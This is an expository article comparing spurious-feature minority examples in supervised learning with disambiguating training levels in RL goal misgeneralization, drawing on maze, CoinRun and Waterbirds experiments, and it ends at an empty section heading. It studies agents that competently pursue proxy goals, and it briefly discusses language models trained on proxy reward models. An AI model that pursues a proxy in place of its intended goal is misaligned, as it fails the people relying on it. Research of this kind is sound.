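# Minority fractions in supervised learning and disambiguating episodes in reinforcement learning: what carries over

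## Minority examples and disambiguating episodes

Supervised learning fits a model to examples labeled with the right answer, such as a photograph paired with the name of what it shows. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. In both settings, the training data can be ambiguous about what the model should learn. If two features of a photograph predict the label equally well in nearly every training example, a classifier may come to rely on either. Similarly, an RL agent may come to pursue either of two goals if both require the same actions in nearly every training episode. Only the few examples in which the features predict different labels, or the few episodes in which the goals require different actions, can resolve the ambiguity.

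Work on supervised learning has produced a good deal of quantitative advice about how many minority examples training needs. Work on disambiguating episodes in RL is newer and includes fewer experiments. Whether the supervised numbers can be used in RL depends on how closely the two settings match, and a concrete example of each makes them easier to compare.

### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds image dataset by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto landscapes from another. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in most training examples even though the label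 does not depend on it. Minority examples are those in which the background points to the wrong label, and the minority fraction is their share of the training set, here 5%. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 4,795 training images: 3,498 of landbirds on land, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land.

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly and get all 240 minority images wrong. Those errors barely lower average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They group the test images by the combination of label and spurious feature, then take the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group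 accuracy. They also used CelebA, a much larger set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair color and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of its 162,770 training images, which is under 1%, and the same kind of network reached 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy.

### A mouse and its cheese

The RL example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a mouse agent on randomly generated mazes. The agent earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ran past it to the corner. It could still navigate mazes as well as before, but it went to the wrong place.

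Here the true goal, the one the reward specifies, is to reach the cheese. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in most training levels. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as one maze layout with the cheese in one spot, and an episode is one attempt at a level. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the true one.

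A policy assigns a probability to each action the agent could take in each situation. The reward is the number the agent receives from the environment after an action. In the maze, it is 1 when the agent reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so reaching the cheese sooner gives a higher return.

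In a policy-gradient method, the agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that situation. The algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to the average of A·∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. This makes actions that did better than average more probable and the rest less probable. Training is usually on-policy, meaning that the algorithm learns from data generated by the current policy, discards them, and collects new data with the updated policy.

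### Ambiguous and disambiguating levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave the maze problem a formal shape. In their version the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and a share of mazes under the experimenters' control has it somewhere else. Write θ for a level, π for a policy, R for the true goal and R′ for the proxy goal, and let V(π; θ, R) be the expected return of policy π in level θ when R supplies the rewards. A level is ambiguous if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

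argmax V(π; θ, R′) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ, R)

Their term for this is "non-distinguishing". For a constant C ≥ 0, a level is disambiguating ("distinguishing") if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. Every level belongs to one of the two classes when C = 0, but with a larger C some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there can lower the true return, but by no more than C.

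A maze with the cheese in the corner is ambiguous, since any mouse that takes the shortest route to the corner also reaches the cheese. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually disambiguating. If the only route to the corner runs over the cheese, however, every corner-seeking mouse collects it, and the maze is still ambiguous. If there are two equally short routes and the cheese lies on one of them, the maze is disambiguating by the definition, but a mouse that prefers the route with the cheese loses no reward for having the wrong goal. This is why the full name in the paper includes the word "possibly". The definition covers only whether pursuing the proxy can reduce true reward, and not whether pursuing the true goal would reduce proxy reward, because only the first kind of loss gives training anything to correct.

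The nominal fraction, α, is the share of disambiguating levels in the distribution that training levels are drawn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues pair it with β, the corresponding share after deployment, and focus mainly on the case where α is close to zero and β is close to one. The standard way to train across many levels is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, so α stays constant. When the distribution can change, the regret of a policy on a level becomes important. Regret is the return of the best possible policy on that level minus the return of the current policy. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

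With these definitions in place, the two settings line up as follows.

| Role | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of training data | An example: one photograph and its label | An episode: one attempt at a level |
| Source of correction | The label | The reward |
| Misleading regularity | Spurious feature (the background) | Proxy goal (reach the corner) |
| Cases that break it | Minority examples (waterbirds on land, landbirds on water) | Disambiguating levels (cheese away from the corner) |
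| Their share | Minority fraction, 5% in Waterbirds | Nominal fraction α |
| What training optimizes | Average loss over examples | Average return over levels |
| Measure of success | Worst-group accuracy | Return on disambiguating levels |

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to the use of unreliable features in supervised learning, and describe both as competent misgeneralization that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare it to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function rather than a policy. They also borrow an assumption from the supervised literature, that the training signal can be trusted in the rare cases. In RL, this means the reward in a disambiguating level must favor the true goal.

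The arithmetic for average loss is the same in both columns. The background-only classifier loses 5 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds because it fails only on the minority. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α of average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this bound to prove a theorem. Suppose training ends at some policy within ε of the best possible average return. If α ≤ ε, the policies that meet this standard include one that pursues the proxy optimally after deployment and falls short on the true goal there by more than βC. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't determine which of the acceptable policies a real algorithm will find, because the proof does not model which policies the algorithm tends to find.

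The match in the row for shares is less exact than it looks. The classifier receives the label of every minority photograph on every pass through the data, whatever it currently predicts. A disambiguating maze yields a reward only if the mouse reaches the cheese. Let q, the choice probability, be the probability that the current policy follows the true goal when the true goal and the proxy differ. If α is 5% and q is 10%, about 0.5% of all episodes contain a cheese reward that a corner-seeking mouse would have missed. The effective fraction, as distinct from α, is the share of training episodes that give the learner a signal for the true goal over the proxy. This distinction matters little in supervised learning, which makes it a good setting for studying the effect of a minority whose signal always reaches the learner.

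### How a small minority moves a classifier

Ordinary supervised training minimizes the average loss over the training set. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives the usual explanation of why the resulting model does well overall but badly on the minority, which is that majority groups have more influence on the average. This explanation is correct, but it understates the minority's influence.

A one-weight classifier shows why. Let it see only the background, coded a = +1 for water and −1 for land, with the label y = +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. It has a single weight w and pays the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−ywa)) on each example. If the minority fraction is m, the average loss is

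(1 − m)·ln(1 + e^(−w)) + m·ln(1 + e^w)

which is smallest at w = ln((1 − m)/m). For m = 5% that is about 2.9. At this point each majority example still pushes the weight up, with a force of 0.05, while each minority example pushes it down with a force of 0.95. A minority image pulls nineteen times as hard as a majority image, because the classifier is confidently wrong about it, and the two camps balance.

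Now suppose the classifier also receives the bird's shape as an input, and shape perfectly predicts the label. Every example pushes the weight on shape up. With the background weight where it has just settled, the total push is 2m(1 − m), and half of it comes from the minority. The total is 0.095 when m is 5% and about 0.02 when m is 1%. So average-loss training does contain a corrective, and for small minorities its strength is roughly proportional to the minority fraction. With no minority, the push shrinks toward zero as the background weight w keeps growing.

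Besides attending to shape, a large network can remove the remaining loss by memorizing the minority images. It fits each one through incidental details, such as an odd patch of foliage or the angle of a wing, that have no bearing on any other image. Figures from Sagawa and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the two. After one pass through Waterbirds, their ResNet-50 got 7.1% of the worst group right in training and 6.7% in testing, so it was relying almost entirely on the background. After 300 passes, it got 100% right in training and 60.0% in testing. It had learned something that applied to new images of waterbirds on land, but much of its training accuracy did not transfer.

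More recent work finds the same pattern. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy on the minority group in CelebA. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the effect to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority examples but hardly affect it on majority examples.

### Why larger models memorize the minority

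Every image shows the bird's shape, so we need to explain why a network with ample capacity would memorize examples instead of learning that shape. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account. Overparameterized models are large enough to fit every training example. The researchers varied model size on CelebA and Waterbirds while training with a reweighted loss, which divides each group's loss by that group's share of the data so that all groups count equally. As the models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, compared with more than 60% for networks large enough to reach zero training error. On Waterbirds, where they fitted a logistic regression to random projections of image features, worst-group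 test error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one.

Without reweighting, size made no such difference. Worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and near 44% on Waterbirds at all sizes tested. Increasing size did harm only when training gave the minority extra weight, because it undid the benefit of that weighting.

To find out what causes this, the researchers used 3,000 synthetic data points, each with some inputs generated from the label (the core feature) and some from a spurious attribute that agreed with the label in 90% of cases. The results depended on the majority fraction (1 minus the minority fraction) and the spurious-core information ratio (the noise variance of the core feature divided by that of the spurious feature, 100 by default). At the default settings, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models leveled off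 around 55%. The harm from model size disappeared when the ratio was low enough, when pure noise replaced the spurious feature, or when the groups were balanced, in which case large models beat all the small ones. A larger majority fraction hurt models of every size, while a more informative spurious feature hurt mainly the large ones.

Their explanation is that training favors whichever solution requires memorizing fewer examples. In Waterbirds, for example, a classifier that uses the background must memorize the 240 minority images to reach zero training error, while one that uses shape must memorize the images in which the shape is hard to make out. If those were 10% of the training set, or about 480 images, training would favor the background; if they were 2%, or about 96, it would favor shape. In this simplified picture, the threshold for the minority fraction varies with how noisy the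 core feature is compared with the spurious one.

Sagawa and colleagues make the idea precise in a linear model with one core input, one spurious input and N noise inputs, which the model can use to memorize individual points. When N is large, logistic regression converges to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest-norm weights that separate the training data by a given margin. Each memorized point adds to the norm. They show that some solution built on the spurious feature has a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority points, whereas every solution built on the core feature alone has a squared norm of at least a multiple of the total number of points. When the minority is a small enough share of the data, the spurious solution therefore has the smaller norm, and training favors it.

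The resulting theorem bounds the worst-group error. For the max-margin classifier with enough noise inputs, this error is at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. For the reweighted classifier with no noise inputs, and hence no room to memorize, it is below 1/4 in the limit of unlimited data. The conditions are extreme. The first bound requires a minority fraction of at most 1 in 2,001 and at least 100 minority points, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples. At that size, the spurious feature must be about 270 times as informative as the core feature. The second bound holds for a minority of exactly 1 in 2,001 and a spurious feature with no noise. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists, but it gives no threshold for a dataset like Waterbirds, which has a 5% minority. The simulations and image experiments suggest that the mechanism operates under much milder conditions.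 The researchers also acknowledge that their model assumes the classifier relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy, whereas in practice the reason may be that the core feature is more complex to compute.

### Reweighting and subsampling

If the outcome of training depends on how much harder one group is to memorize than another, removing majority examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by randomly cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on the full, reweighted set and 25.6% for the best small network. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's 11.3%.

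Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, but subsampling can work better even though it discards data, because the two methods differ once the model reaches zero training error. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so the weights have almost no effect when every loss is close to zero. In the linear model, reweighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. Subsampling changes which points the model has to fit, and therefore which solution it learns.

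Reweighting works better if training stops before the model has fitted everything. In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues drew from each group with equal probability, tried several strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), and kept the model from the training pass with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. It did not help on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction, where accuracy went from 66.4% to 64.8%. The gains also depended on minority examples in the held-out data. For Waterbirds, the held-out set was balanced between backgrounds, so the choice of when to stop relied on a larger share of unusual images than the training set had.

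### Five candidate lessons

Five generalizations from this literature might apply to disambiguating episodes, but the evidence for them is uneven even in supervised learning.

1. A few percent of minority examples is often enough. Waterbirds has 5% and blond men make up under 1% of CelebA, and in both cases the right training method reached a worst-group accuracy above 80%. Under plain average-loss training the same shares gave 60.0% and 41.1%, so "enough" depends heavily on the method. An early RL result points the same way: in a platform game called CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization by moving the coin in just 2% of training levels.

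2. The absolute number of minority examples matters as well as their share. In the memorization account the share does most of the work, and the subsampling result supports it, since the number of blond men stayed fixed while the error collapsed. But small groups also generalize poorly because they are small. In a strongly regularized Waterbirds model, Sagawa and colleagues found a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Allowing for a gap proportional to 1/√n, with n the size of the group, lifted worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. For the related problem of rare classes, *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature matches all n examples of the rare class with probability 2^(1−n), which halves with each added example and does not depend on the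 size of the common class. Small counts can also do harm: in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), 100 images, less than 0.2% of the training data, were sufficient to teach networks a false association, and sometimes 10 or 20 were.

3. An easier spurious feature demands more minority examples. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives the converse, that when the spurious feature is weaker the minority has to be smaller before the model fails to the same degree. "Easier" covers several properties here, among them lower noise, larger magnitude and greater simplicity, and the experiments seldom separate them. RL adds one more. Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals to be easier to learn partly because they can be denser, with more frequent rewards along the way than the true goal offers.

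4. Reweighting or resampling can partly replace the collection of more minority examples. It costs no new data, but it requires knowing which examples belong to the minority, or a method for guessing. It also fails in large models that fit everything, unless something holds them back. The natural RL equivalent is to play disambiguating levels more often than they would come up by chance.

5. A larger model or longer training can leave the minority memorized instead of generalized from. The effect of size is clearest under reweighting, and the effect of duration depends on the objective. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% after one pass through the data and 41.1% after fifty. With the ordinary average loss it went the other way, from 25.0% to 41.1%. Longer training hurt a model that had already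 learned to serve the minority and helped one that had not.

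## Experiments that vary the share of disambiguating levels

The evidence on how many disambiguating levels an RL agent needs comes from a handful of experiments in simple games. Researchers train agents with a chosen share α of levels that separate the true goal from the proxy, then test them on levels nearly all of which do. The share that brings good results ranges from about 1% to 10% across games. Some of this spread comes from differences between the games, and some from how the researchers measured success.

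### Coins, cheese and monsters

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, the agents ran to the end of the level and generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere. They then trained a series of agents with the coin at a random accessible spot in a growing share of levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, 2% was the smallest non-zero share in the experiment, and a smaller one might have done nearly as well.

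Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They called it a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck on ordinary training levels, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end of a randomized level. A single score would have mixed the two, even though an agent could learn the right goal while losing skill on more varied levels.

In the maze experiment, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16 across training runs. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. However, agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

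That result is hard to express as a value of α. Suppose the region is two squares wide and two high. Three quarters of the cheese positions are then outside the corner square, so most levels separate "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner square". Hardly any separate "reach the cheese" from "go to the corner area and take any cheese nearby". With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, four extra steps lower the return by about 0.4%, so a mouse with this looser goal loses very little return in training. The value of α therefore depends on which proxy the designer is considering, and a level that rules out one proxy may not rule out a similar one.

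Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the share indirectly, by changing episode length. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn no reward, but they destroy monsters on contact, so the best policy collects shields while monsters are around and apples afterwards. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, and an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when they are useful.

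Agents trained on 25-step episodes and tested over 200 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step ones. Moving from 25 to 100 steps changed the training data a lot. Trained agents have often destroyed every monster by step 25, so most of a 100-step episode can take place after the monsters are gone, a situation that 25-step episodes lack. The experiment shows that more disambiguating experience helps, but it doesn't locate a threshold.

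The 25-step agents also failed only partially. They collected more apples than an agent devoted to shields would have, so their behavior fell somewhere between the two goals. Shah and colleagues note that even the short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart, since agents sometimes received reward for eating apples and never for a shield.

### Successes that happen by chance

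A CoinRun agent that runs to the right will run into many coins on the way. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even agents never trained on a randomized level showed less goal misgeneralization than this baseline. They may have been slightly drawn to the coin, or some may have died or got stuck before the end of the level, which did not count as misgeneralizing.

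Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show that the raw success rate in *CoinRun* can be misleading. They trained a standard agent with the coin always on the right, using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, as Langosco and colleagues had. On 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A scripted policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got it 55.50% of the time, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it had learned to seek the coin.

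The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test levels, since the sampling error with 50,000 levels is about 0.2 points. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was looking for coins. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it survived to run into more coins. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it, which supports this reading.

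The same paper gives an idea of how an agent with the right goal would score. Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, a proprietary method from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked. ACE uses unlabeled images from the new levels to propose two possible reward functions, and a person picks one. The resulting agent turned back for coins and scored 71.70%. This is a company's test of its own method, and 71.70% is probably well below the best possible score. Still, the agent that searched for coins had a success rate only 16.2 points higher than one that ran blindly to the right.

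A more informative measure would place each score between a floor and a ceiling:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a policy that ignores the true goal, and the ceiling is the score of one that pursues it. With 55.50% as the floor and 71.70% as the ceiling, the standard agent scores 0.22 instead of 0.59. Even 0.22 is probably too high, because the scripted policy was worse at staying alive. An equally skilled agent that ignores coins would give a better floor.

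Success rates from different CoinRun papers cannot be compared directly either. Armstrong and colleagues report a quite different score from the one in Langosco's paper, and say that one of that paper's authors confirmed the two groups used different baselines.

### A sweep from 0.001% to 10%

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most thorough test of α, using three kinds of maze on a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

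- **Cheese in the Corner** is the maze from the previous section. The proxy is to reach the top left corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish** adds a dish. The dish and the cheese share a square in ambiguous levels and are usually apart in disambiguating ones. Only the cheese earns reward, but reaching either of them ends the episode.
- **Keys and Chests** rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. With 3 keys and 10 chests, it makes sense to collect every key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that has come to value keys for their own sake wastes time on keys it cannot use.

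The split into ambiguous and disambiguating levels is only approximate in Keys and Chests, because the best route depends on the layout. Even with few keys, a mouse can lose a little reward by collecting them too eagerly.

For each game, the researchers wrote one generator for ambiguous levels and another for disambiguating ones, and mixed their output. They varied the share of disambiguating levels, α, from 0.001% to 10%, with extra runs at 0% and 100%, and tested every trained agent on 256 disambiguating levels. Under domain randomization, agents misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, they generalized correctly from about 1%. These thresholds are rough because the tested shares were spaced logarithmically. They also apply to a fixed training distribution. Agents trained with methods that choose levels by regret mostly generalized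 correctly at smaller shares.

An agent could also score low on disambiguating levels because it had failed to learn the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They tested the agents on ambiguous levels, where nearly all of them did well. The exception was Keys and Chests at α = 1, where the agents had never trained on a level with few keys. They also scored the agents on the proxy goal, which was never a training reward. In the two cheese games, agents with low true return in disambiguating levels had high proxy return, so they were competently pursuing the wrong goal. Keys and Chests has no clear proxy score, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. There were at most three chests to open, so a mouse with more than three keys was holding some it could not use.

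The runs at α = 0 and α = 1 give a floor and a ceiling, which raw CoinRun scores lack. The ceiling is below a perfect score because some mazes can't be solved. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the disambiguating levels and about 18% of the ambiguous ones.

Average return also doesn't show whether an agent is unreliable everywhere or fails only in certain places. To find out, the researchers took one trained agent for each setting in Cheese in the Corner, fixed the walls and the starting square, and moved the cheese through 122 positions. With larger α, the agents reached the cheese in more positions, but some had blind spots, where they did badly despite coping with other positions. These results cover one wall layout and one training run out of eight, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is.

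Two further experiments changed the mazes but kept the basic design. In one, the researchers limited where the displaced cheese could appear in Cheese in the Corner, using square regions of different sizes around the top left corner. Agents trained with domain randomization got low returns for every region size when tested with the cheese anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had found that larger regions helped, but their region applied to every training level, whereas here it applied only to the share α. More variety within that share did not make up for its small size.

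The other experiment changed how prominent the proxy was. The mouse in Cheese on a Dish receives its surroundings as a stack of binary grids: one for the walls, one for its own position, one for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid because the mouse would otherwise have little reason to prefer the dish to the cheese. With only one dish grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small α, but adding more dish grids made misgeneralization much more likely.

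The 1% threshold applies to the version with six dish grids and would change with a different number of grids. The result supports the finding from supervised learning that more minority examples are needed when the spurious feature is easier to learn. It is also less confounded than much of the supervised evidence, because the rewards, walls and routes stayed the same.

### Why training can overlook a rare level

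Abdel Sadek and colleagues link the thresholds to their Theorem 1 (see the previous section), under which a proxy-seeking policy can count as near-optimal when α is at most the tolerance ε. The proof constructs such a policy and adds up what it loses.

Let V* be the best possible average return in training, made up of A on the ambiguous levels and D on the disambiguating ones, with all returns between 0 and 1. Then

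V* = (1 − α)·A + α·D

A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level also earns A in ambiguous levels, by the definition of an ambiguous level, and at least 0 in disambiguating levels. Its average return is therefore at least (1 − α)·A, which equals V* − α·D. Since D is at most 1, the policy's return falls short of V* by at most α.

In every disambiguating level, the policy constructed in the proof also pursues the proxy in a way that earns a true return more than C below the best possible. This is possible because the policy observes which level it is in and can behave differently in each one.

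The bound assumes the worst case, in which the proxy earns nothing in a disambiguating level. Let L be the average return that a proxy-seeking policy really loses there. Its loss in training is αL, so it counts as near-optimal whenever

α ≤ ε / L

Chance successes make L smaller, so the proxy is still good enough at a higher share of disambiguating levels. If a corner-seeking mouse happens to collect half the available return, L is at most 0.5, and α can be twice as large before the policy falls outside the tolerance.

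The same arithmetic may also explain the blind spots. A policy that follows the proxy in a fraction f of disambiguating levels and the true goal in the rest loses αfL, so it remains near-optimal as long as f ≤ ε/(αL). If ε is 1% and L is 1, the policy can fail in all disambiguating levels when α is 1%, in half of them when α is 2%, and in a tenth when α is 10%. On this account, raising α gradually reduces how many blind spots an agent can have and still be near-optimal, which fits the pattern in the maps.

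The argument applies almost unchanged to supervised learning if accuracy replaces return and the minority fraction m replaces α. A background-only classifier then counts as near-optimal whenever m ≤ ε.

Training usually minimizes the logistic loss, however, and this changes the condition. The background-only classifier from the previous section, at its best weight, has an average loss of

−m·ln m − (1 − m)·ln(1 − m)

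For m = 5% this is about 0.20, and for m = 1% it is about 0.056. A classifier that uses the bird's shape can bring the loss close to zero. With a 1% minority, the background-only classifier is therefore near-optimal only if the tolerance is above 0.056, more than five times the minority fraction. The logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, whereas missing a cheese reduces the return by at most the cheese's value. The argument still holds for supervised learning, but a minority of a given size is harder to ignore there than in reinforcement learning.

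The theorem can't predict a threshold unless ε is known, and ε is difficult to determine because about the same possible loss in average performance led to very different outcomes in two games. The standard CoinRun agent got 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, so it lost at most 41 points of success in disambiguating levels. When α is 2%, that is less than 1 point of average success in training, yet agents trained at 2% were much better at going for the coin. In Cheese in the Corner, a corner-seeking mouse also loses at most 1 point of average return when α is 1%, but the trained mouse learned the wrong goal.

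### From shares to counts

Supervised learning papers often report the number of minority examples as well as their share. The RL papers mostly give shares, but readers can work out the counts from the training settings.

In each training cycle, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps, or 32,768 steps in all. They trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese games, or about 6,100 cycles and 1.56 million levels. The number of episodes may be higher, because an episode ends early when the mouse reaches the cheese.

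| α | Disambiguating levels in training | Average frequency | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16 | One every 391 cycles | Misgeneralizes | Misgeneralizes |
| 0.01% | 156 | One every 39 cycles | Misgeneralizes | Misgeneralizes |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | One every 4 cycles | Misgeneralizes | Misgeneralizes |
| 1% | 15,600 | 2.6 per cycle | Misgeneralizes | Generalizes correctly |
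| 10% | 156,000 | 26 per cycle | Around the threshold | Generalizes correctly |

The most striking case is the corner maze at 1%, where the mouse met about 15,600 levels with the cheese away from the corner and still learned to go to the corner. The cheese was unreachable in 7% of those levels, which leaves about 14,500. Keys and Chests ran for 400 million steps, so a 1% share meant about 31,000 levels, and that was not enough either.

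These are large numbers by supervised standards. Waterbirds has 240 minority images, and Sagawa and colleagues trained on them for 300 passes, or 72,000 presentations. PPO made five passes over each batch of mazes before discarding it, so the corner maze at 1% gave about 78,000 presentations of a disambiguating level. The bird classifier reached 60.0% accuracy on its worst group, while the mouse still misgeneralized. The comparison is loose because the minority fraction was 5% for the birds and 1% for the mazes, and because a level contains many decisions while an image has one label. Still, the fact that a few hundred images sufficed doesn't mean that a few hundred disambiguating levels will.

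Counts do not transfer well from one RL game to another either. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so 2% was about 2,000 levels. If the agents divided their time evenly among levels, they spent around 4 million of their 200 million steps in those 2,000. In the corner maze at 1%, the mouse spent 2 million steps in 15,600 disambiguating levels, nearly eight times as many levels as in CoinRun. The CoinRun agents improved greatly, but the mouse did not improve enough.

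Several differences between the experiments might explain this. A CoinRun agent that only runs to the right still hits many of the displaced coins and gets the reward for them. Langosco and colleagues also used a learning rate and a bonus for varied behavior that were each ten times as large as in the two cheese games. No one has changed these factors one at a time while also varying α, so it is unclear how much each affects the threshold.

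In the sweep by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the share of disambiguating levels cannot be separated from their count, because the amount of training within each game was the same at every α. A run with ten times the share also had ten times the count. Training longer at a fixed share raises only the count, and in Cheese on a Dish it helped only slightly.

### Variation between training runs

Each point in the sweep is an average over several training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. An average return halfway between the floor and the ceiling could come from eight agents that each succeed half the time, or from four that learned the true goal and four that learned the proxy.

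*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied how much the random seed matters. It started from another maze by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and picked the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the images for the agent had made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

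They too had to allow for chance successes. A mouse on its way to a visible line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% success rate as a full preference. They also removed dead ends from the mazes so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other.

The first experiment trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each on 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. The training procedure was identical for all 100 agents except for the random seed, so the seed alone caused these differences.

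The researchers traced much of this to color channels. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on green will still recognize a green line, while one that relies on red will recognize the gem instead. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

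In a larger experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers found other outliers of this kind and put their frequency at around 1 in 500.

None of their agents trained on disambiguating levels, so the experiments measure how much goals vary when α is zero. It is still unknown whether a few percent of disambiguating levels would make the runs agree or only change the proportion of agents with each goal. Either way, the small number of runs limits what we can learn from the thresholds. If one run in ten ends with the wrong goal, a set of eight runs has a 43% chance of including no such run. If the rate is one in 500, that chance is 98%.

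### Language models

No comparable experiment with language models seems to have been published, although the literature is large and could easily contain one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the usual setting for RL with these models. A policy-gradient method raises the average proxy reward over a distribution of prompts, in the hope that the true reward will rise too. The proxy is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

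A direct test of α would need a different design. In the mazes, the reward comes from the true goal, and the proxy is only something the agent might learn instead. When the training reward is itself a proxy, the prompts on which it disagrees with the true reward train the model away from the true goal, so adding more of them would make the problem worse. An experiment equivalent to the mazes would use tasks with a reliable reward, such as programs that the researchers can test in full, and vary the share of tasks in which a shortcut and the intended solution earn different rewards.

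## What a label teaches and what a reward teaches

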